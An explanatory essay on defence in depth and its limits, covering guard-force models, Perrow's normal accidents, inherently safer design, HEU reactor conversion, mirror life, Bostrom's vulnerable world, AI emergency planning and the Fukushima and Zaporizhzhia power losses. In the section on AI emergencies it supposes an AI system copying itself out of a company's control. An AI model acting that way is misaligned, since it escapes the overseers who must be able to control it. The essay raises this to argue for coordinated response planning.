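| Subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplies by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Multiplies by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| Multiplies by 1.2 up to ten guards, starting from 10% | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% | over 99% |

The collapse at six guards occurs only because the model subtracts a fixed amount for each added guard. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently think the guards are useful. But he had no data on the real curve either. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but warned that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

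Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms with managers who keep hiring guards as long as security seems too low. He reports support for two of them. Common-mode error made security fall. Shirking wasted guards and made the common-mode problem worse, but did not make security fall on its own. Overcompensation did not make it fall either, but it led managers to take on more risky work until the defences were only just adequate and an infiltrator could make them inadequate.

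These results depend heavily on assumptions that no data support. In a 2007 conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that managers can properly supervise only ten guards. If the force grows to twelve, each guard becomes 20 times as likely to be an infiltrator, and one infiltrator adds ten times the attackers' original strength. With these figures, hiring more guards was almost certain to reduce security. His assumption about shirking is milder than Sagan's, because a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so a large enough force can always make up for shirking. He recommends expanding supervision along with the guard force, which suggests that the danger comes from adding guards without more supervision.

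### What would refute the theory

The claim that accidents are inevitable is almost impossible to refute. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster every year, it has about a 1% chance over a century, and disaster is nearly certain over a long enough time. The same is true of any hazard whose yearly chance never falls towards zero, however simple or loosely coupled the system is. A long run without accidents is weak evidence against the claim, because Perrow expects system accidents to be rare.

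He made one numerical forecast. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power, and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. But the term "near accident" is so loose that both sides could have claimed to be right. Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant.

The worst disasters of the following years also give Perrow's theory little support. He decided that the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. This shows that he did not claim every disaster for his theory, but it also means, as Hopkins objects, that the theory explains relatively few accidents.

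High-reliability theorists answered Perrow with counterexamples, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow had argued that tightly coupled systems need quick orders from the top, while complex ones need people on the spot to use their judgement, and that it is hard for an organisation to do both. On a carrier's flight deck, officers give orders through a strict hierarchy, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can halt operations. If carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, their safety records are strong evidence against his argument.

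Dulac and colleagues deny that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are complex and tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, and a carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert a landing. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which hardly fits Perrow's idea of complexity. These are good points, but they expose a weakness in Perrow's theory. If people can decide that a system was loosely coupled after they learn that it is safe, no safe system can count as evidence against the theory.

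The other side has a similar problem with its definition of high reliability. Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier researchers, called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that one can imagine a failure at almost any second, so nearly every organisation would qualify. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

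To test Perrow's theory fairly, researchers would rate the complexity and coupling of many plants before looking at their accidents. If the complex, tightly coupled plants had no more system accidents than the rest, that would count against the theory. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker did something like this for the petroleum industry in 1999 and that their results support the theory. This kind of comparison would not show that safeguards cause the accidents, however, because plants may have more safeguards when they are more dangerous to begin with.

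Testing whether a safeguard does more good than harm requires comparing total accidents, including any the safeguard causes, at similar plants before and after they add it. Flying has become far safer as airliners have gained many safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that added protection generally backfires. Perrow accepts that commercial flying is about as safe as any risky activity can be.

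Perrow advised scaling back or abandoning systems that could cause a catastrophe and could not be made simpler or less tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Lifeboats, for example, can save a ship's passengers even if nobody predicted why it would sink. Designers can also remove unnecessary complexity or replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, which reduces the need for safeguards.

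## The cases for removing the hazard and for preparing to absorb failure

Chemical engineers have argued since the 1970s that it is better to do without a hazardous material than to guard it. The best-known advocate of this view was Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, who summed it up in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. In June 1974 a pipe failed at a chemical works at Flixborough in England, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The plant held so much cyclohexane because only about 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, and the rest went round again. Kletz thought engineers should ask why a plant needs so much of a dangerous substance before asking how to keep it in.

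### Inherently safer design

Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design. Designers can use less of a hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it cold or diluted, or simplify the plant so people have fewer chances to make mistakes. Nitroglycerine manufacturers, for example, used to stir about a tonne at a time. A later design mixed the ingredients so well that the reactor needed to hold only about a kilogram.

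Extra safeguards make an escape less likely but don't reduce the hazard itself. Storing less of a dangerous substance limits the damage even if every safeguard fails at once, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether the safeguards are independent. The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate, made on the way to the plant's final product. The plant stored tens of tonnes of it for convenience, but could have held far less by using it up as it was made.

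Kletz shared Perrow's suspicion of added safety equipment, but he wanted to redesign dangerous plants, while Perrow was ready to close some. Redesign can move a hazard elsewhere. A factory with a smaller tank may need more deliveries by road. Refrigerator makers replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

Perrow sorted technologies by how much catastrophe they could cause and how costly the alternatives were. He argued for abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He favored restricting marine transport and DNA research, which society could hardly give up but could make safer. He thought chemical plants, aircraft, dams and mines needed only modest improvement. His verdict on nuclear power depends heavily on what replaces it. Smoke from coal plants kills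 many people every year in normal operation, and a ranking by catastrophic potential gives those deaths little weight.

### Taking bomb material out of research reactors

The longest-running attempt to remove a nuclear hazard aims to replace highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope U-235. Many research reactors used HEU as fuel, and terrorists who stole enough of it might be able to build a bomb. Since 1978 the United States has helped reactor operators switch to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% U-235. This fuel is of no practical use in a bomb, even if thieves get past every guard and steal it.

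The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reported its 111th success in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). That total includes reactors that shut down instead of switching fuel. An earlier count of 109, in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, also included five facilities that make medical isotopes. The number of reactors that switched fuel and kept running is therefore lower than 111.

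Whole countries have also given up the material. By April 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their HEU, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from the American nuclear security group NTI, counts 25 countries that gave up all their HEU or separated plutonium, another bomb material, over the past two decades. Another 24 countries still have some. If Ukraine had not given up its HEU, Russia's invasion could have left the material in a war zone, where guards and fences might not have lasted.

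The major producers of molybdenum-99, which doctors use in millions of scans a year, have all stopped using HEU, though they missed their 2015 deadline. At the turn of the century they used 40 to 50 kilograms of it a year, more than enough for one bomb. Opponents of conversion had worried about lost benefits, and as late as 2006 specialists doubted that the most powerful research reactors, or the factories that make isotopes for medical scans, could manage without HEU.

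The remaining reactors are harder to convert because many have unusual designs that no approved low-enriched fuel suits. The 111th facility, in Japan, needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel, which took a decade of work and help from South Korea and France. It stopped operating in 2021 and in December 2025 was still waiting for permission to restart. The United States also has unconverted reactors. In June 2026 its regulator and the NNSA scheduled a two-day meeting on new fuel for three of them (NRC, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion*, 2026).

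Politics can cause longer delays than engineering. Venezuela's only research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but its HEU stayed for another three decades. A team removed it within months of the United States ousting President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). No country had given up its last civilian HEU in the previous eight years. Even Norway, which has hosted the main international meetings on the subject since 2006, has not eliminated its own. It agreed in 2021 to dilute its HEU with American help, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. to help rid Norway of HEU* (2021), and said in its 2026 *NPT* statement that it was still working to reduce its holdings.

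Converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to another fuel is a favourable case for removing the hazard. Inspectors can weigh the uranium and watch it leave, and each shipment gives thieves one fewer target, whatever other countries do. A university also gains no advantage over its rivals by keeping HEU if another fuel works as well. None of this applies to weapons programmes. The nuclear-armed states still have more than 1,000 tonnes of HEU, most of it military.

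### Smallpox and mirror bacteria

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still officially hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO's member states agreed in the 1990s that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but have repeatedly postponed it. The virus no longer circulates and most people alive have no immunity to it, so an escape could be disastrous. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, caught it in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a smallpox laboratory. Those who want to keep the stocks argue that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns.

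Smallpox could return from somewhere else, as that reply assumes. In 2014 staff at a US government campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom, which shows how hard it would be to prove that no other country has any. Canadian researchers have also built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they ordered by mail. Destroying the official stocks would still prevent an escape from the two laboratories, but it would no longer remove the hazard. Synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because researchers who urgently needed the virus could probably remake it.

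Something is much easier to give up before anyone has made it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses that attack bacteria, recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists warned of the danger to living things. Mirror life is still hypothetical, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Mirror-image molecules may make useful medicines, so a ban has to separate that chemistry from steps towards a whole organism.

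Some scientists are campaigning to ban or heavily restrict mirror life, according to Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026). They partly succeeded in July 2026, when the Trump administration stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The funding ban is part of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which also covers re-creating eradicated agents such as smallpox. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years.

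The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research in the United States would take legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work even when others pay for it, but a company that receives none does not have to report anything. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the policy, reports that as of September 2026 no government had banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was appropriate yet.

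Most of that dispute concerns the rest of the policy, which bans funding for several kinds of experiment that make pathogens more dangerous. It defines these experiments by their likely results, not by a list of organisms. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the rules could prove too loose or too strict. Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer laboratories and better training instead. This argument for layered controls over removing the hazard is stronger for tuberculosis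 than for mirror bacteria, where a ban would stop little research and an escape might be impossible to reverse.

### When the hazard is knowledge

Nobody can remove an idea from a country by shipping it out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

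Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have struggled to keep the secret, because he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed physics departments, some of the physicists would have worked out the reason. In reality, bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

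Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, the world cannot dependably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

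Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and ruinous. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He would also speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. If a weapon stays much easier to make than any defence against it, however, this would only delay the danger.

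Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose the world has 1,000 such people, and a new weapon would lead to devastation if some unknown minimum number of them existed. Suppose also that this minimum is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. Halving the group to 500 would prevent devastation only if the minimum is between 500 and 1,000. That is about 0.3 of one range out of three, or a 10% chance. With six ranges it would be 5%. Bostrom gives the same rough figures for how much halving the group would reduce the risk.

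He therefore turns to controls that most people would find alarming. If one person in a million could not be deterred, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the feed and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Strong global governance would also be necessary, because an attack could begin in a single country that refused to take part, and because states themselves may have reasons to use a devastating weapon.

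Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He declines to judge whether the controls would be worth their dangers, which include permanent despotism. A world government could also become a single point of failure, which layered controls are meant to avoid. Waiting for proof is risky too, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis must therefore decide whether to create the powers of a police state without knowing whether the weapon will ever exist.

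### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted attempts to foresee every danger. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Money spent on preventing a predicted disaster is wasted if a different one happens. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against many dangers, including those nobody predicted.

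Wildavsky also argued that benefits and dangers usually come from the same things. A vaccine may harm a few people and save many more. If regulators demand proof of safety before anyone may try something new, people lose the safety it would have brought and the lessons of its failures. He still favoured anticipation for dangers people understand well and can predict.

Wildavsky and the defenders of reactor safety disagree about how to handle uncertainty. The IAEA puts prevention first because a damaged plant's behavior is hard to predict, whereas Wildavsky would put more into general capacity to respond because the original accident is hard to predict. He and Perrow both expected failures, but Perrow wanted to give up technologies whose failures would be catastrophic, while Wildavsky wanted societies to keep experimenting and recover from their mistakes. Aviation supports Wildavsky's view,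 since airlines learned from crashes that were terrible but limited.

Some people in biosecurity also take this approach. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives response and resilience their own chapters alongside prevention. As the title suggests, preparing to absorb an attack may also help prevent one, because attackers have less to gain from attacking a society that can recover quickly.

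### A registry of plans for AI emergencies

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies building the most advanced AI systems have neglected planning how to respond to failures. Their published safety policies describe tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a worrying result would trigger, but contain much less about what companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would do together if those safeguards failed. If an AI system copied itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable, the people who needed to act might be discussing such an event with one another for the first time, because each company's triggers are internal.

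Even if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous failures, the chance of stopping 100 in a row is only about 37%, assuming each outcome is independent. Mengesha argues that because some failures will get through, additional effort may achieve more if it goes to response, though he does not conclude that companies should spend less on prevention.

Companies have little reason to make that effort themselves. A company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave managers free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. If a company publishes a precise trigger, a false alarm damages its credibility, and a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

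Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biology laboratories. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and new scenarios would draw on drills and real incidents. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

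The registry could start small, with a few willing participants and regular exercises. But Mengesha recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or mistake filing a plan for being prepared. Companies might also lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. The experiments he cites suggest another limit, because companies would learn from the registry how others intend to respond but not how close they are to disaster. In those experiments, players had to contribute enough to avert a climate catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point lay.

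In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and that institutions should reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If those effects came slowly, institutions would have time to adapt, but Mengesha fears that AI emergencies may leave too little time to learn by experience.

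### Harms that leave no second chance

Resilience does little for the people in a city hit by a nuclear weapon. The harm is instant, so anything that could save most of them has to work beforehand. But survivors elsewhere can still rebuild, and stored food could keep many of them alive after a nuclear war, which is why the three-layer model of extinction risk includes resilience as a separate layer.

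Irreversible harm is a different problem because it can be slow. A mirror bacterium might take years to spread through soil and water, which would give governments time to respond but perhaps no way to remove it. Wildavsky's method of learning from errors assumes that people can correct them, so for harms of this kind the case for prevention or removal is stronger than the case for resilience. Mengesha accepts this for the worst AI risks, where he thinks prevention still has the highest expected value.

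## Whether layers fail independently

The less a society can trust the layers between a hazard and a disaster, the more it needs to remove hazards or prepare for failure. The case for trusting them relies on the product rule, which multiplies the layers' failure probabilities and assumes that the layers fail independently. But real layers almost always share something, such as a power supply, a building or a maintenance crew. The dispute is over how much this sharing matters and whether anyone can measure its effect in advance.

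### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two layers each fail 1 time in 100. By the product rule, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a single event, such as a flood, can disable both, and let q be the chance that this event strikes when people need the layers. If the layers otherwise fail independently, the chance of total failure is

P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × p₁ × p₂

The first term covers cases in which the shared cause occurs, and the second covers cases in which both layers fail separately without it. If q is 1 in 1,000, the total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 900. The pair fails eleven times as often as the product rule predicts, even though the shared cause is ten times rarer than either layer's own failures.

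A third layer of the same quality hardly helps if the flood can reach it too. The chance of total failure falls from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000, whereas the product rule gives 1 in a million. A much less reliable layer would help more if the flood could not reach it. If that layer failed 1 time in 10, regardless of whether the other two had failed, the chance of total failure would fall to about 1 in 9,000.

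Testing the layers one at a time is unlikely to reveal the problem. The shared cause raises each layer's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%, and it would take roughly 40,000 tests to tell those rates apart. Testing both layers together would reveal the problem sooner, but only if the shared cause can occur during a test. Joint tests could therefore detect the effect of a bad batch of fuel but would probably miss that of a great flood.

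### The beta factor

Engineers seldom know q directly, so they often estimate it from the failure rate of a single piece of equipment. In the beta-factor method, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes which also disable its duplicates. If a pump fails with probability Q, the shared part is βQ and the pump's own part is (1 − β)Q. For two pumps,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

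Analysts usually set β for duplicate equipment between 1% and 10%, and many start from 10% when they have no better data. The table shows the chance that every pump fails if each fails 1 time in 100.

| β | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a β of 1% doubles the chance that both pumps fail. At 10%, adding more pumps cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 1,000. This simple version is too pessimistic about large groups, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every pump. More elaborate versions add parameters for causes that disable only some pumps.

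Joint failures are rare, so analysts have little data on them. They pool records from many plants and have to judge, for instance, whether two pumps that broke down a week apart had the same fault. The method suits similar machines that do the same job, but it is little help in assessing a flood that reaches pumps, batteries and switchboards together. Analysts have to model such a flood separately, which requires them to anticipate it and estimate its size fairly accurately.

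### The wave at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had several estimates of how high a tsunami might reach at Fukushima Daiichi, its six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The IAEA lists them in its 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

| Estimate or event | Height |
|---|---|
| Original design, from a 1960 tsunami that began in Chile | 3.1 m |
| Largest tsunami the seawalls were designed to stop | 5.5 m |
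| TEPCO's revised estimate in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | About 15 m |
| Largest wave on 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The original designers relied on historical records, which showed no large earthquake just offshore. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck similar parts of the Pacific rim in 1960 and 1964, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off Fukushima. The trial calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there instead of relying on local history.

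TEPCO responded to the 6.1-metre estimate by raising some pump motors. It was not yet convinced by its own calculation of 15 metres, so it asked a civil engineering society to review the method. The review was still going on when the tsunami struck. In the meantime, TEPCO did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators, and the regulator did not make it act, so the latent failure remained.

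Protection against shaking was much better, because Japanese engineers took that hazard most seriously and left generous margins for it. The earthquake shook most of the reactor buildings considerably harder than their designers had expected, yet the IAEA found no sign of significant damage to safety equipment.

### Level by level

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the other three were already down for maintenance. The shaking cut every power line into the site, so the plant lost part of its first level of defence, normal operation. Emergency diesel generators started for all six reactors, as designed. The seawalls stopped the first wave about 40 minutes after the earthquake, but the second wave went over them ten minutes later.

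Of the plant's 13 emergency generators, only one kept supplying power. If each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of losing 12 would have been less than one in a billion trillion. Most needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the pumps that supplied it. Three were air-cooled, so they did not need the pumps, and the flood apparently left them undamaged. But the electrical equipment connecting two of them to the plant was in a basement and flooded. The third, at Unit 6, was higher up in a separate building and kept running.

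Batteries were supposed to provide control power for eight hours if the generators failed. At Units 1, 2 and 4, water disabled the batteries or their connections within 15 minutes. Operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors. They had no written procedure for losing the generators and batteries together.

The three reactors that had been running then failed at very different speeds.

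| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power after the flood | Lost within 15 minutes | Lost within 15 minutes | About two days |
| Built-in emergency cooling lasted | Off when the wave hit, and never restarted | About 68 hours | About 35 hours |
| Core damage began | After 4–5 hours | After about 76 hours | After about 43 hours |
| Attempt to vent the containment | Succeeded after 14.5 hours | Failed | Succeeded, with interruptions |

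Unit 1 had a cooling system that worked without pumps. Operators had switched it off just before the wave, following a procedure meant to stop the reactor from cooling too fast. Some of its valves were designed to close if they lost control power, and they probably did. Unit 2 had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. Its designers expected it to run for at least four hours, but it ran for almost three days without batteries because operators had started it before the flood. The pump was the most independent layer in the three damaged reactors, and it gave the staff time that they could not fully use.

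Staff tried to replace the lost cooling with fire engines. A fire engine could push water into a reactor only if the pressure was below about 8 bar, and Unit 1 was at about 70. The valves for relieving the pressure needed electricity and compressed air. At Unit 3, workers took batteries out of cars to operate the valves. Pressure in Unit 1 fell on its own, most likely because the molten core had broken through the reactor vessel.

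Venting the containments depended on the same missing power and compressed air, so workers had to open valves by hand in high radiation. They also waited for confirmation that people had left a nearby town, which meant that evacuation, at the fifth level of defence, delayed venting, at the fourth. All three containments eventually failed.

Nitrogen inside the containments prevented hydrogen from exploding there, but the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings. On 12 March, workers finished connecting mobile power and a seawater line to Unit 1. Minutes later the reactor building exploded, damaging both. Two days later an explosion at Unit 3 wrecked fire engines and hoses and closed the route for venting Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also reached the Unit 4 building through shared ventilation and exploded there, although Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. Failures at one unit spread to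 others, much as Perrow would have predicted.

A shared connection also saved one reactor, Unit 5. Engineers had earlier laid cables between pairs of units so that one could power the other, and Unit 6's surviving generator supplied Unit 5. Both reactors reached a safe state. Such links can spread a failure or help contain one, so complete separation is not always the safest design. The four other nuclear plants along the coast also shut down all their operating reactors safely.

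### Evacuation and its toll

As conditions worsened, the authorities enlarged the evacuation zone to a radius of 3 kilometres by 21:23 on the first evening, 10 kilometres early the next morning and 20 kilometres that evening. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and many were still unable to return in 2015.

Fukushima Prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, mostly of older people whose health failed after they had to leave their homes. Some patients died during or soon after hurried moves from hospitals and care homes. The count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so it overstates deaths from the nuclear evacuation. In 2018, Japan's government attributed a death to radiation from the accident for the first time, that of a worker with lung cancer. Nobody knows how many cancers the evacuation prevented, but this emergency layer also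 killed some frail people because they were moved quickly and without proper care.

### What the IAEA found

The IAEA concluded that the flood at Fukushima Daiichi "simultaneously challenged the first three protective levels" of defence and caused common-cause failures at each. The fourth level, which deals with severe accidents, lacked the instruments, power and procedures it needed. Key equipment was neither high enough nor in watertight rooms. Safety studies had missed the plant's vulnerability to flooding and overestimated what people could do in an accident. Planners had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once, or the loss of all power for more than a short time.

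Yukiya Amano, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, blamed a widespread belief in Japan that an accident like Fukushima was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this belief, and neither the regulator nor the government challenged it. It was also a common cause of failure, because it weakened design, training, regulation and emergency planning together, even though they were not physically connected.

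The IAEA still considers defence in depth sound and attributes the Fukushima accident to poor application. The evidence on the flood supports this, since higher switchboards or watertight rooms could have preserved much of the plant's power. But it gives less reason to expect that the principle will prevent the next accident. Floods had already disabled equipment at a French plant in 1999 and an Indian one in 2004, so Japan's engineers had warnings, but the principle did not ensure that anyone acted on them.

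### Equipment kept elsewhere

After the Fukushima accident, many countries ran "stress tests" of their nuclear plants. Designers normally show that a plant can survive a chosen flood or earthquake. In a stress test, analysts also examine what would happen in a more severe event, and look for "cliff edges", where a slightly larger event would cause a much worse outcome. One cliff edge at Fukushima was the height at which a wave could enter the basements. Plants also installed more backup power and water supplies, according to the IAEA. Japan's new regulator, set up in 2012, strengthened the rules for preventing one cause from disabling all safety functions.

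The IAEA's advisers proposed six priorities in 2012, which the agency published with the findings of an experts' meeting. They included portable pumps, hoses and generators for emergencies "of whatever origin". American plants keep such equipment on site and can call for more from shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Equipment far from the plant can survive a flood that destroys everything on site, and its users do not have to predict which part of the plant will fail. This equipment is the mediocre but separate third layer in the earlier calculation.

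Portable equipment becomes less independent of a plant's other defences once it arrives. By 10:15 on the morning after the tsunami, 23 power-supply vehicles had reached Fukushima Daiichi, but they could not help until workers had found undamaged equipment to connect them to and laid cables through the wreckage. Fire engines could not pump water into a reactor while its relief valves stayed shut. A portable pump depends on passable roads, fuel, working connections and people who can get near the reactor. An earthquake may affect all of these, and a disaster at several plants could leave them competing for equipment from the same depot.

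The remedies therefore make the layers less dependent on each other, but not fully independent. How much they help depends on details, such as whether a plant has connection points on opposite sides of a building and whether crews have practised in the dark. A stress test also covers only the hazards its designers include. Most designers had storms, floods and earthquakes in mind, and few expected a nuclear plant to spend years on the front line of a war.

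### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Its six reactors are shut down, but the fuel in them and in the storage pools still needs cooling. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost all off-site power for the 28th time since the invasion, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

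Ten high-voltage lines served the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant before the war. By October 2024, only two remained and the plant had lost all external power eight times, according to the IAEA's *Update 252* (2024). On 13 December 2025, military activity disrupted the Ukrainian grid and both lines failed together, which the IAEA's *Update 333* counts as the 12th total loss. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reports that the main line went out of service on 24 March 2026. With one line left, any failure of that line cut off all external power. More than half of the 28 losses came in the last year.

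The backup generators have worked each time. In November, four of the plant's 19 generators started automatically. Staff later stopped two to save fuel, turned off the site's heating and shut down the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. Temperatures rose slowly but stayed within normal limits, so staff could run the pumps intermittently. After an 18-day outage that ended in September, the plant's operators reported normal radiation levels, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

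The plant could run on so little power largely because the reactors had been off for years, so their fuel gave off far less heat than the fuel at Fukushima, where the first core began to melt within hours. Shutting the reactors down removed part of the hazard, as Kletz would have advised. Staff have also built a dam to secure water for some of the cooling systems, according to the IAEA's *Update 311*. But fuel could still melt if the generators stopped and nobody restored power in time. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the generators "the last line of defence" in a statement carried by the Ukrainian nuclear company Energoatom.

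Having 19 generators protects the plant well against breakdowns. If each generator breaks down on average once in 1,000 hours of running, it has less than a 1% chance of failing in an eight-hour outage but about a 35% chance in an 18-day one. Staff could cope with those failures because they would have so many spares. But all 19 generators burn diesel, so they would all stop if the fuel ran out.

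During the August outage, the IAEA warned that the plant could lose all power within about ten days unless someone repaired the line or delivered more diesel. Military activity had both cut the line and postponed a fuel delivery planned for May, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*. Several dozen tonnes then arrived from nearby stores. Another 100 tonnes came by 1 December, reportedly the first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The two accounts may count deliveries differently, but in both the fuel supply depends on roads in a war zone.

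Repairs also depend on the war. Technicians cannot work on the line until both armies agree to stop firing and someone has cleared the mines. Some Russian soldiers were injured clearing mines during a ceasefire in June, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026). A ninth local ceasefire, arranged by the IAEA, allowed technicians to reconnect the plant on 5 December after eleven days. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that the generators have had to run for much longer than backups normally do.

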